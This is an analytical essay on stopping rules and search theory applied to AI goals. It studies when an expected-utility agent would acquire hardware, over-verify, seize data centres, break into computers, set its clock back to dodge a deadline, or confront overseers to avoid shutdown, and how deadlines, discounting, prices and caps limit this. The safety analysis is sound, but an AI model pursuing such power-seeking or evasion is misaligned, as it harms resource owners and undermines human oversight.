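Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes a searcher, Pandora, who can pay to open any of several closed boxes. Each box has its own known probabilities of different rewards, and she may keep only the best reward she finds. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the certain reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop when the best reward she has found is higher than the reservation price of every unopened box.

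This rule can favour long shots. In Weitzman's example, one technology costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Another costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. On its own, the first is worth 55.5 and the second 19.7. Yet the best plan starts with the second, because the search is over if it succeeds and the first technology is still available if it fails.

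The contents of Weitzman's boxes are independent, so finding one empty tells Pandora nothing about the others. If she had an endless row of identical boxes, each holding the reward with the same probability, she would either open none or keep going until she found it. The agent in the formula eventually gives up because it is unsure whether the target exists at all, so each failed day makes success on later days less likely. Separate doubts about each day, however large, wouldn't have this effect.

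### Problems of unknown difficulty

So far we have assumed that the agent knows λ, its chance of success per day if success is possible. This is often unrealistic for research problems. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that we don't know, even to within a factor of ten, how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor or to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

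In one model, a problem has a fixed but unknown difficulty D and is solved once someone has spent D units of work on it. If we know almost nothing about D, every doubling of effort should have about the same chance of being the one that solves the problem. After z units of work without success, the chance that the next unit solves it is 1/(z × ln(y/z)), where y is the greatest difficulty that seems plausible. If D instead follows a Pareto distribution, the chance is α/z, where α is a constant. In both models, this chance is roughly inversely proportional to the work already done, except when z is near y in the first.

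Cotton-Barratt doesn't derive a stopping rule, but one follows from his hazard rates. With the Pareto distribution, the agent stops when (α/z) × V = c, at z = αV/c. The length of the search is therefore proportional to the reward, not to its logarithm.

He notes that the Pareto model assumes the problem is solvable. Suppose instead that the agent thinks there is only an even chance that the problem is solvable, and that a solvable problem would take between one day and a million days, with each factor of ten equally likely. At the start, the chance of success on day t is 0.5/(13.8 × t), where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. After t days of failure, the agent divides this by the chance of having failed so far, which is always between 1/2 and 1, so the hazard rate still falls roughly as 1/t. The table compares this agent with the one in the first example, at the same cost of $1,000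 a day.

| Reward | Days until stopping, hazard rate known | Days until stopping, difficulty unknown |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 220 | 42 |
| $10 million | 460 | 465 |
| $100 million | 691 | 5,245 |
| $1 billion | 921 | 60,145 |

An agent with a very valuable goal is willing to search much longer if it has no idea how hard the goal is. With a reward of a billion dollars, the agent that knows its hazard rate gives up after two and a half years, while the agent that doesn't know the difficulty is willing to search for 165 years. The agent that knows its hazard rate is prepared to spend 22% of the smallest reward but less than 0.1% of the largest, while the other is always prepared to spend about 4–6% of the reward.

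The exact relationship between reward and stopping time depends on the model. If the difficulty of a solvable problem follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1, starting at one day, and the problem again has an even chance of being impossible, the agent stops after 31 days for the smallest reward and 100 days for the next. Search time grows only with the square root of the reward, because each failure is stronger evidence that the problem is impossible.

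Certainty again makes the agent less willing to stop. If it is sure that a million days would be enough, its chance of success per day starts to rise again towards the end of the range. A reward worth more than about 30% of the cost of searching for all million days would then keep it searching until it succeeded.

These models assume that the agent learns nothing from its work except that it hasn't succeeded yet. Cotton-Barratt points out that we can be confident spending another $100 on fusion won't solve the problem today, because we can see the solution isn't close. Similarly, a mathematician who has proved half the steps of a theorem knows more about her progress than how many days she has worked.

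### Discounting

An agent that discounts the future values a reward less the later it arrives, but in the basic problem this doesn't change when it stops searching. On the last day, the agent weighs the resources that day's search uses against the chance of a reward on the same day, and discounting affects both equally. Halac and colleagues note that the discount rate drops out of their formula for this reason.

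An agent that discounts the future values the search as a whole less. In the first example, a discount rate of 0.1% a day reduces the expected profit from about $290,000 to $274,000, but the agent still stops after 220 days. It may turn down the search if it has to pay a large sum to begin.

Discounting matters when the benefits of success come later. Weitzman's reservation prices fall as the interest rate rises, or as it takes longer to learn what an opened box contains. The effect is even stronger in the model of Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005). *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* describes a bandit, or slot machine, with two levers. The safe lever pays a steady income s. The risky lever is either bad, and never pays anything, or good, and pays out at random times, for an average income of g. The first payout proves that the risky lever is good, and the agent can then keep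 pulling it forever.

In a 2003 version of the paper, by Cripps, Keller and Rady, they show that a single agent should give up on the risky lever when its belief that the lever is good falls to

μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs),

where μ is the discount rate divided by the hazard rate. This is the earlier stopping condition in another form. The cost of a day is the safe income the agent gives up, and the reward is the first payout plus the discounted value of all the extra income that follows.

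Suppose the safe lever pays $1,000 a day, a good risky lever averages $2,000, and p and λ are as before. With a discount rate of 1% a day, the agent gives up after about 70 days. At 0.1% it gives up after about 240 days, and at 0.01% after about 460. As the discount rate approaches zero, the stopping time grows without limit, even though every day of searching costs $1,000. A perfectly patient agent, whose discount rate is zero, never gives up, because success would repay any finite cost. Designers who want an agent to stop can therefore consider its discount rate as well as what its search costs.

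Keller and colleagues mainly studied several agents who can see one another's results. Each would like the others to do the searching, so together they search too little. In the equilibrium where all the agents behave alike, they give up at the same belief as a lone agent would, so ten agents do no more searching in total than one. They would search more if they cared about one another's payoffs, because each would then count the benefit of a discovery to all ten.

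### Very large rewards

A search goal can also have an unlimited reward. Suppose an agent reads random digits and, when it stops, receives 100^k dollars, where k is the length of the longest run of sevens it has found. The next N digits have a 1/10^N chance of all being sevens, which would make the reward at least 100^N dollars, so this outcome alone adds at least 10^N dollars to the expected value of reading N more digits. For a large enough N, that is more than the current reward plus the cost of reading the digits. Whatever the agent has found, it therefore always has a better plan than stopping, and it never receives anything because it is paid only when it stops. Ferguson mentions problems of this kind in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, where the worst thing an agent could do is continue forever, and an agent that looks one step ahead does so.

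The trouble arises because the reward grows faster than its probability shrinks. A comment on the LessWrong post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues that unlimited utilities are basically acceptable if extremely good and bad outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, if the agent receives 5^k dollars for a run of k sevens, each extra seven makes a run ten times rarer but only five times more valuable. At a cost of a tenth of a cent per digit, this agent stops at its first run of ten or more sevens, although its possible reward still has no limit.

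With some rewards, it isn't clear what "best" means. Ferguson and Klass discuss searches in which the expected gain and expected loss are both infinite, so the expected payoff doesn't exist. One could limit the comparison to plans that have an expected payoff, but this seems to imply that any such plan, however bad, is better than one without. They suggest that standard utility theory would need to be extended to handle such cases.

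If a reward is finite but enormous, an expected-utility maximiser will keep searching even when success is extremely unlikely. The agent in the first example stops when its belief falls to c/(λV), which can be one in a trillion or less if the reward is large enough. Many people would call it reckless to continue at such odds, but it is hard to find a satisfactory rule that avoids this.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. Imagine a long series of gambles that starts with a certain reward. At each step, the chance of winning falls by a thousandth of itself and the prize becomes ten times larger. Each gamble seems better than the one before. But after 50,000 steps, the chance of winning is about 2 in 10^22. There are three possible responses:

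- Accept the last gamble in place of the certain reward, which is reckless.
- Refuse at some step, which is timid, because it means turning down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- Prefer each gamble to the one before it but not the last to the first, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

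Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two. It would be too timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

The timid response at least gives a search a stopping time. An agent that ignored any chance below one in a million that the target exists would stop after about 1,380 days in the first example, however large the reward. But the agent has to apply the rule to the search as a whole. A search with a one-in-a-billion chance of success per second has about a 3% chance of success in a year. An agent that judged each second separately would ignore every one of those chances and never begin.

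Another timid approach is to cap utility. If V can't exceed some maximum, the formula limits how long the search can last, provided time and money still count as costs. The agent that looks for sevens in pi has such a cap, since its utility never exceeds 1, but it gives its costs no weight.

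## How search and verification create demand for resources

The stopping formula treats the agent's computing power as constant. An agent that can use its hardware to get more hardware also has to choose when to build and when to search, and building first is usually better when the search is long. Even after finding the run, the agent may seek more resources to check that the run is really there.

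### Building before searching

Suppose an agent has T years to find a run of k sevens in pi and cares about nothing else. At any moment it can use its hardware either to calculate digits or to obtain more hardware, for instance by earning the money to buy it. While it builds, its capacity grows at a rate g, so after s years it has e^(gs) times as much as at the start. If it builds for s years and searches for the rest, the number of digits it covers is proportional to

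e^(gs) × (T − s),

which is largest when T − s = 1/g. The agent has the best chance of success if it builds until 1/g years before the deadline and only then starts to search.

In one day, a computer can either search or help build a fraction g of another computer, which will then search for the remaining time. Building leads to more searching as long as g times the number of days remaining is greater than 1.

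If capacity doubles every year, g is about 0.69 and 1/g is about 1.44 years. With a ten-year deadline, the agent builds for about 8.6 years. By then it has 377 times its original hardware, and in the remaining 17 months it searches about 54 times as many digits as it would have by searching for all ten years.

This adds fewer than two digits to the length of the pattern the agent can expect to find. Whether that matters depends on k. Suppose the original hardware could cover 10^15 digits in ten years. For a run of 16 sevens, building first raises the chance of success from about 9% to 99%. For a run of 1,000, both chances are so close to zero that no person would care about the difference. The agent still prefers to build first, because doing so is 54 times as likely to succeed.

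A longer deadline makes building much more attractive. With 20 years, the agent ends up with about 386,000 times its original hardware, although it can expect to find a pattern only four or five digits longer than if it had searched the whole time. With less than 17 months, it doesn't build at all. *Superintelligence 12* also argues informally that short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to fulfil, should make investing in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the problem.

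Slow growth has the same effect as a short deadline. If capacity can grow by at most 10% a year, perhaps because hardware is scarce and its owners won't sell, an agent with a ten-year deadline does best by searching from the first day.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow warns against assuming that an agent would interrupt its work in this way. An agent that most wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to take a break to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful. It could have that preference if it values the activity of calculating, or cares much more about early digits than late ones. But neither reason applies to an agent that cares only whether it has found a run by the deadline, and in the example, an 8.6-year break lets it calculate 54 times as many digits.

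### Putting off the search forever

An agent without a deadline never reaches the point 1/g years before one. Suppose the agent knows that pi is normal, expects to last forever and doesn't discount the future. It is certain to find its run eventually, whether it starts searching today or spends another year building first, so it loses nothing by waiting. It can reason the same way next year, and if it always waits, it never searches.

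The agent strictly prefers to wait in a slightly different case, where its hardware wears out ten years after it stops building. Each year of delay then doubles the number of digits it will cover, so its chance of success keeps rising towards 100%. Every starting date is worse than the one a year later, so no date is best.

Both cases resemble the procrastination paradox, a puzzle about an endless series of agents, each of which can press a button. Each agent gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses the button. The first agent reasons that a later one will press it, so it doesn't. If all the others reason the same way, nobody presses the button. In another version, a single agent gets a larger reward the longer it waits before pressing, so it always has a reason to wait longer.

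The paradox depends on an endless future in which delay is free. Even slight impatience gives the agent a starting date, but that date can be late enough for an enormous amount of building. Suppose the agent discounts success at a rate r. If it builds for s years and its hazard rate is then H per year, the value of its plan is

e^(−rs) × H / (H + r).

This is largest when H = g − r. If r is greater than g, the agent never builds. Otherwise it builds until its hazard rate reaches g − r, unless it starts above that level.

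For example, suppose an agent is certain that its run exists and has a one-in-a-million chance per year of finding it with its present hardware. If capacity doubles every year and the discount rate is 1% a year, the agent builds for about 19 years and then searches for another year and a half on average. Searching from the start with only its present hardware would take a million years on average. At a discount rate close to zero, the agent still builds for about 19 years, because that is nearly the quickest way to find the run. Discounting stops the agent from postponing the search indefinitely, but it still acquires almost 700,000 times as much hardware as it began with.

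Bostrom considered whether discounting would eventually stop an agent from expanding through space. Because nothing travels faster than light, the agent's resources could grow only as a power of time, while the discount on future resources would grow exponentially. He argued that the agent would keep expanding anyway, because the resources needed to send out a spacecraft in 100 million years are discounted by the same factor as the resources it would bring in. The discount rate drops out of the basic stopping formula for the same reason.

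### Doubt after success

An agent that has found its run may still have a use for hardware. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained why, using an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After the millionth paperclip, the AI can still assign some probability to having miscounted, or to having hallucinated or misremembered making them. Its utility depends on how many paperclips there are, not on how many it believes there are. So if another count could reveal a mistake in time to correct it, counting again has a higher expected utility than stopping.

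Bostrom's 2012 paper makes the same argument using the example of an AI that makes 32 paperclips. The AI tests whether the paperclips meet their specifications, tests them again to make doubly sure, and keeps acquiring resources for more tests. According to Bostrom, this happens only if acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility.

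*Task (AI goal)*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses an example from Disney's version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. The article supposes that the broomstick is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise.

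This goal looks limited in every way. It concerns one small object, has a deadline, and yields maximum utility once the cauldron is 90% full.

However, the broomstick can't be certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or its memory might be faulty. Statisticians have a principle called Cromwell's rule, which says never to give a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the broomstick is 99.99% sure, another bucket might raise this to 99.991%, and since it ignores the mess, it pours another bucket. After that, there is always a plan that takes slightly more effort and has a slightly better chance of success. The deadline limits how long the broomstick can work but not how much effort it can put in before one o'clock.

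Pouring another bucket is different from checking, since the broomstick can add water without finding out whether the cauldron needs it. Similarly, in Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an AI that has to paint one car pink can make success slightly more likely by painting every car it can reach. An agent that has found a run of sevens could also look for a second run as a spare, if it is allowed to name more than one position. If each find has an independent 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that both are false is one in a million.

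Doubt about whether a result is correct can turn a finite task into an open-ended one. A program that prints the first million digits of pi stops after the last digit, but an expected-utility maximiser whose only goal is for the printed digits to be correct could keep recalculating them on other machines.

### One more erg

According to Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if, for every prospect it could choose, there is another that it prefers and that takes one more erg of energy to bring about. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, about enough to lift a milligram by a centimetre.

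If the agent's chosen plan left an erg unspent, some plan that used one more erg would be better, so the agent wouldn't have chosen the best plan available. Any improvement counts, however small, so a 0.9999 chance of a pink car beats a 0.999 chance.

The argument also works with steps larger than an erg, which is too little energy for another bucket of water or another check of a proof. If the agent can always improve its plan by using another kilowatt-hour, its best plan leaves less than a kilowatt-hour unused.

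An agent that wants only to find a run of sevens meets this version of the condition before its search succeeds, as long as it can use more energy to compute more digits. It may still meet the condition afterwards, if it can use more energy to run more checks. The condition fails if the agent values something else it could do with the energy, if the energy has no use, or if getting it would put the goal at risk. Most objections to the argument are that one of these will usually be true.

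### What another check is worth

A small penalty per check is enough to make an agent stop checking. Suppose a result has a 1% chance of being wrong, each check halves the remaining chance of error, and the agent can fix any error it finds without penalty. A correct result is worth 1,000,000 to the agent, and each check carries a penalty of 1. The first check removes half of the 1% chance of error, so it is worth 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 5,000. Each later check is worth half as much as the one before, so the agent stops after 13 checks because the 14th would be worth only about 0.6.

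| Checks done | Remaining chance of error | Value of the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,200 | 156 |
| 10 | 1 in 102,400 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 1 in 409,600 | 1.2 |
| 13 | 1 in 819,200 | 0.6 |

The agent stops after 13 checks because the resources needed for a fourteenth would be worth more than the check itself. It would stop after 23 if a correct result were worth a thousand times as much, and it would never stop if checks used no resources.

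In practice, running the same program twice reproduces the same mistakes, so repeated checks don't keep halving the chance of error. Suppose that in a tenth of the wrong finds, the agent's usual checks miss the error every time. The agent still does 13 of those checks, but about a 0.1% chance of error remains. If a computer of a different design, running a newly written program, would catch half of these cases, it is worth 500 to the agent, which buys it at a price of 400. So doubt can create demand for new kinds of equipment as well as for more time on the old kind.

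Assuming free repairs is often unrealistic for a search. If the agent discovers that its run of sevens was a calculation error, it has to resume searching and may never find another run. If its chance of finding one is only 1%, the first check is worth 50 instead of 5,000, and the agent stops after six checks. Bostrom notes that in the standard model, information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing. An agent that could do nothing about a false find would therefore have no reason to check for one.

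Costs may also fall as the agent's technology improves. Bostrom gives the example of a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. Launching one successful probe could be enough to colonise much of the universe. If each check costs half as much as the last, every check in the example is worth 5,000 times its cost and the agent never stops. By its own reckoning, its total costs stay below 2, however much of the universe the probes take apart. Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could have reason to expand this way, because it could use the extra resources to defend the planet and to calculate better ways of using what was there.

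### The milk errand

Gallow describes an agent whose only goal, delivering a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, seems to need no extra resources. Improving its own intelligence or hoarding materials would only delay the delivery, so an instrumentally rational agent would just go to the store.

One reply is that the agent would fetch the milk first and then convert the Earth into computers to confirm that it had done so. This over-verification problem, which also appears in the paperclip argument, arises here because "as soon as possible" sets no deadline. If the agent discovers after a year that it delivered the milk to the wrong house, a late delivery is still better than none. Nothing it learned after ten minutes could help if the goal had required delivery within that time.

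Gallow's example also depends on the errand being short. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that survival is useful to a coffee-fetching AI only until it has the coffee, while goals with a broader scope lead to subgoals on much larger scales and longer timescales. Finding one run of sevens can take a very long time if the run is rare, even though the goal sounds as modest as fetching coffee. The agent with a one-in-a-million chance per year also aimed to get its result as soon as possible, and the quickest plan involved 19 years of building.

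### What the agent has to lose

Acquiring resources can be risky because people may resist, and if they switch the agent off, it may lose the chance of success it already had. In the earlier example, the agent had a 40% chance of finding its run with its own computer and a 45% chance with a data centre. If a failed takeover would end the search, the agent should attempt the takeover only if the chance of failure is below about 11%.

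The same calculation gives a more worrying result when the target is very rare, because an agent with little hope of success has little to lose and so is less cautious. The agent with ten years to find 1,000 sevens has almost no chance of success whatever it does, but building first makes success 54 times as likely. It would therefore build first even if doing so carried a 98% chance of being shut down before it could search.

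Over-verification is harder to justify for an agent that has to meet its goal repeatedly. Consider an AI that must make exactly ten million paperclips every year. After thousands of counts, the chance that this year's total is wrong is tiny. Taking over the planet to get resources for another count might provoke human resistance or cause an unforeseen disaster, and either could stop next year's production. Even a small risk of that would outweigh the benefit of the extra count.

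But this doesn't protect against an agent whose goal needs to be met only once. If the agent has reported the position of a real run of sevens, nothing anyone does can make the report false. If the report is wrong, resources might help the agent correct it. So if the agent tried a takeover and failed, it would lose only the chance to carry out safer checks, and once it had run out of those, it would lose nothing.

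### Agents with more than one goal

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that these arguments tend to treat an intelligent agent as a single optimiser whose overriding goal determines everything it does. People don't spend their lives recounting paperclips, partly because they have other things to do. Bostrom's argument already allows for this, because it applies only when no other action has a higher expected utility.

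Having several goals restrains an agent only if at least one of them conflicts with taking more resources. An agent searching for runs of sevens in pi, in e and in the square root of 2 has to divide its hardware among three searches. It will stop rechecking the first find sooner if it can use the same computers for the second search, but it still has as much reason to acquire a data centre. Concern for the people who depend on that data centre would give it a reason to leave the hardware alone.

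Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make this point with nation-states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people in other states. Similarly, AIs might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that he thinks people often run together:

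- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad has many uses for money, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, Gallow says being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

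Neither point does much to restrain an agent whose only goal is to find a run of sevens, because it gives no weight to the rule of law and values time only for searching. Thorstad's argument is better understood as a challenge to explain why anyone should expect to build such an agent. He discusses another search goal, imagined by Stuart Russell, in which an AI has to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that AI systems needn't read instructions so crudely.

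The reply shows that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do during a long task, since a system can describe the right behaviour in a conversation and still act differently. It also has no bearing on a system whose designers deliberately gave it only one goal.

### Predicting what an unknown agent wants

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power, without knowing what the agents' goals are. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut itself down. Each room offers several possible futures, while shutdown offers only one. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the possible states, at least as many favour entering a room as favour shutting down.

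Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there, so designers could remove the danger by providing it. But a sophisticated agent might recognise that Dreamland's states are all much the same. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown is also in doubt.

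This seems a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, but it doesn't apply to the searching agent, because we already know what that agent wants. Dreamland contains no runs of sevens, so the agent has no reason to go there, and it wants hardware to calculate digits. Gallow's results also concern an agent whose desires are unknown. He shows that if we choose an agent's desires at random, it is as likely to prefer any one option to another as the reverse. This gives us no reason to expect agents in general to prefer resources, but the result doesn't apply once we know the agent's goal.

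*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a position between Bostrom and his critics. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. In one definition, an agent gains power if its old range lies strictly inside its new one, so that it can shift any distribution it could previously achieve slightly towards any outcome it likes. He proves that an expected-utility maximiser with randomly chosen goals will almost certainly prefer the more powerful position. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

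He suggests that money, energy and computing power may expand an agent's range in this way, although he admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. An agent that buys a data centre, for example, can't spend the same money on a laboratory. Tarsney shows that many options therefore can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. His results are more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that position would leave open almost everything it could otherwise do.

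The gaps in Tarsney's ranking mostly disappear for a known search goal. A data centre and a laboratory may offer different kinds of power, but only the data centre can calculate digits of pi, and the agent can compare any two plans by their chances of finding the run of digits it is looking for. It might still prefer buying a small data centre to seizing a large one. The closer it gets to absolute power, the less anyone could do to make the seizure risky.

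## Limits written into the goal: deadlines, prices, caps and fixed amounts of work

A designer who wants to keep the search for sevens small can change what the agent gains from it. The table compares seven versions of the goal, all for an expected-utility maximiser, by whether they limit how long the agent searches, how much it acquires and how much it checks. It uses these symbols:

- F is 1 if the agent correctly reports the position of a run of k sevens, and 0 otherwise.
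- t is the time of the agent's first correct report.
- V is the reward for success.
- X is the amount of resources the agent uses, and c is the price of each unit.
- A is 1 if the agent gives a valid proof that no such run exists, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if the agent reports correctly whether the first N digits contain a run, and 0 otherwise.

| Goal | Utility | Limits search time? | Limits acquisition? | Limits checking? |
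|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a run | F | No | No | No |
| Find a run, with a cap on the reward | V × F or the cap, whichever is smaller | No | No | No |
| Find a run by Friday | F if t is no later than Friday, otherwise 0 | Yes | Only if there is too little time to build | Only by the time left |
| Find a run, with a discounted reward | e^(−rt) × F | No | Only if r is greater than the growth rate of hardware | Only before the report |
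| Find a run, with a price on resources | V × F − c × X | Usually | Yes, for resources the price covers | Yes, if checks have a price |
| Find a run or prove there is none | 1 if F or A is 1, otherwise 0 | Only if one of the two is within reach | No | No |
| Examine the first N digits and report | C | Yes | Yes, except for checking | No |

### Capping the reward

A cap helps if the agent would otherwise get more value from every run it finds, because further runs add nothing once it reaches the cap. But the original goal is worth at most 1 to the agent, so a cap of 1 changes nothing, and a cap of 1/2 halves the value of every plan without changing their order. If a data centre raises the chance of success from 40% to 45%, the agent still prefers the plan that includes it.

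A goal can also cap the value an AI places on resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar or unit of computing power matters less to them than the one before. The suggested utility function is 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses value. With α at 0.01 per dollar, owning the universe is worth hardly more to the AI than owning a thousand dollars. If such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and a promise of payment has a 51% chance of being honoured, an offer of $394 is enough to make it prefer the payment.

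The search for sevens already has a utility function of this shape. The chance of finding a run of k sevens in N random digits is about 1 − exp(−0.9 × N/10^k), which is the same formula with digits in place of dollars and 0.9/10^k in place of α. If k is 10, an agent that can read a trillion digits is almost certain to succeed and would gain almost nothing by gambling for more. If k is 1,000, the curve is nearly straight over the 10^120 digits that Lloyd's limit allows, so the agent would turn down 49% of the universe's computing power for a 50% chance of getting all of it. Whether this bounded utility makes an agent cautious or reckless depends on how much of the reward the agent can get with the hardware it already has.

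Forethought describes two ways the proposal can fail. An AI that is almost certain its rebellion would succeed will still rebel. If α is too large, the AI may prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of being paid $394.

### Deadlines

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a deadline mainly as a restriction on the utility function. Under a fixed deadline, an action that ends the job has the same utility at any time before the deadline, and actions after the deadline have no effect on utility. The agent therefore gains nothing by finishing early, so it can spend most of the available time building hardware without losing utility, as the agent with ten years to search did.

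Whether a deadline leaves time to build more hardware depends on how many times the agent can double its capacity before then. If capacity doubles once a year, five days is far too short, and the agent should start searching at once. If the agent can double its capacity every six hours, perhaps by breaking into other people's computers, five days is long enough for 20 doublings, as many as in the earlier example with a 20-year deadline. The agent again ends up with about 386,000 times its original hardware.

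*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* similarly argues that an AI has reason to attempt a takeover only if its time horizon is long enough for the takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to serve its goal. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers an AI that cares only about its reward during one training episode. If a takeover will not be feasible for at least six months and the episode ends sooner, the AI has no incentive to attempt one. It might even report other AIs that were planning one if doing so earned it more reward.

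*Scheming AIs* also compares maximising paperclips across all of time and space with making three to five of them before 5 pm. With the smaller goal, it seems much easier to get more than 99% of the available utility without any destructive behaviour, especially if the AI is not arbitrarily powerful. A deadline doesn't make every search this safe. An agent looking for two sevens by Friday can be practically certain of success using a laptop, but one looking for a thousand sevens can get almost none of the available utility by modest means, so it still prefers whichever plan covers the most digits.

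*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defines open-ended goals as those without restrictions in time and space, such as maximising pleasure, and calls "have fun tonight" closed-ended. Finding a run by Friday is therefore closed-ended in time. But the agent can always use more hardware before Friday, so a deadline alone doesn't limit how much effort is useful to the agent.

A deadline also has to be one the agent can't move. *Scheming AIs* notes that the more someone relies on a short horizon for safety, the more they need to make sure it holds. If the success condition reads the date from the agent's own computer, the agent can get more time to search by setting the clock back.

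A real deadline removes the agent's reason to continue afterwards, but doesn't give it a reason to behave well. Arbital points out that a broomstick told to fill a cauldron by one o'clock could destroy the world afterwards, since nothing in its goal forbids this.

### Discounting

A discounted reward makes the agent prefer to succeed sooner, but it still prefers succeeding late to never succeeding. At a discount rate of 1% a day, a run found in ten years is worth about one seven-quadrillionth as much as a run found today. If searching doesn't reduce the agent's reward, even that small value is enough to keep it searching.

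Discounting limits how many checks an agent makes before it reports. Suppose a result has a 1% chance of being wrong, each check takes a day and halves that chance, and the discount rate is 0.1% a day. The third check raises the chance of being right by 0.125 percentage points, which is worth the delay. The fourth would raise it by only 0.0625 points, so the agent reports after three. It loses nothing by continuing to check after that, in case it finds a mistake it can still correct. If faster hardware cut the time per check to an hour, the fourth check would be worth waiting for, so the agent has a reason to want faster hardware.

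An agent that discounts future rewards steeply has much less reason to confront people to avoid being shut down. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an agent receives the same reward at every step until its overseers shut it down. It can instead confront them, which carries a one-time penalty but ends the risk of shutdown. Suppose the overseers have a 1% chance of shutting it down each day. Confronting them is then worth at most about one day's reward to the agent at a discount rate of 10% a day, about 50 days' reward at 1%, and about 900 days' reward at 0.1%.

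Impatient agents can still seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) finds that the discount rate affects which actions count as seeking power. Short-sighted agents might tend to accumulate power that is immediately useful, while very patient agents might tend to accumulate power that lasts. A high discount rate keeps the agent that looks for sevens from spending years on a chip factory, but not from seizing a data centre that is already running.

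### Putting a price on resources

If resources have a price, the agent compares what each plan costs with how much it adds to the chance of success. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for StorageReview's record calculation of pi comes to about $1.37 per trillion digits. Finding 16 sevens in a row at that price would cost about $15,000 on average, so an agent with a smaller reward would never start. A thousand sevens would require a reward of about 10^988 dollars. At any realistic price, the agent would not begin that search unless it expected to find a much quicker method than reading the digits.

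The limit depends on the ratio of the reward to the price, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the price. An agent that doesn't know how hard its problem is may be willing to spend about 5% of the reward, however large the reward is, as in the earlier table of stopping times. A designer who sets V at a trillion dollars to show how much the result matters has in effect approved a search costing tens of billions. If the target certainly exists and the hazard rate is constant, an agent that finds the first day worthwhile will search until it succeeds, which is why a price is listed in the table as "usually" limiting the time.

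The price also has to cover everything the agent can affect. Suppose the reward is $1 million and a data centre would raise the chance of success by five percentage points. The data centre is then worth $50,000 to the agent, so the agent won't rent it for $80,000. But if the price applies only to money the agent spends, breaking into the data centre counts as free, because the cost falls on its owners.

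A designer could also get the sign wrong by charging the agent for its net spending, so that money it earns offsets its costs. Its utility would then rise with every dollar of profit, whether or not it ever found a run, and the search for sevens would become a goal of making as much money as possible. Charging for the gross amount of resources used avoids this.

Economists have a similar choice between prices and caps for limiting pollution. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests using both for AI, through physical limits on data centres' energy use and Pigouvian taxes, which make users pay for the harm they do to others. With a high tax, resource-intensive uses are viable only if they bring proportional benefits. The tax works well if users estimate those benefits sensibly. An agent that values a run of sevens at 10^988 dollars would pay any tax, but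 a physical limit applies regardless of how much the agent values success.

### Accepting a proof that there is no run

An agent can stop searching once it has a proof that its target doesn't exist, if the goal counts such a proof as success. This was the remedy for an agent that looks for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis. It helps much less with the search for a thousand sevens in a row in pi, because mathematicians expect that pi contains them and, if so, no proof of their absence is possible.

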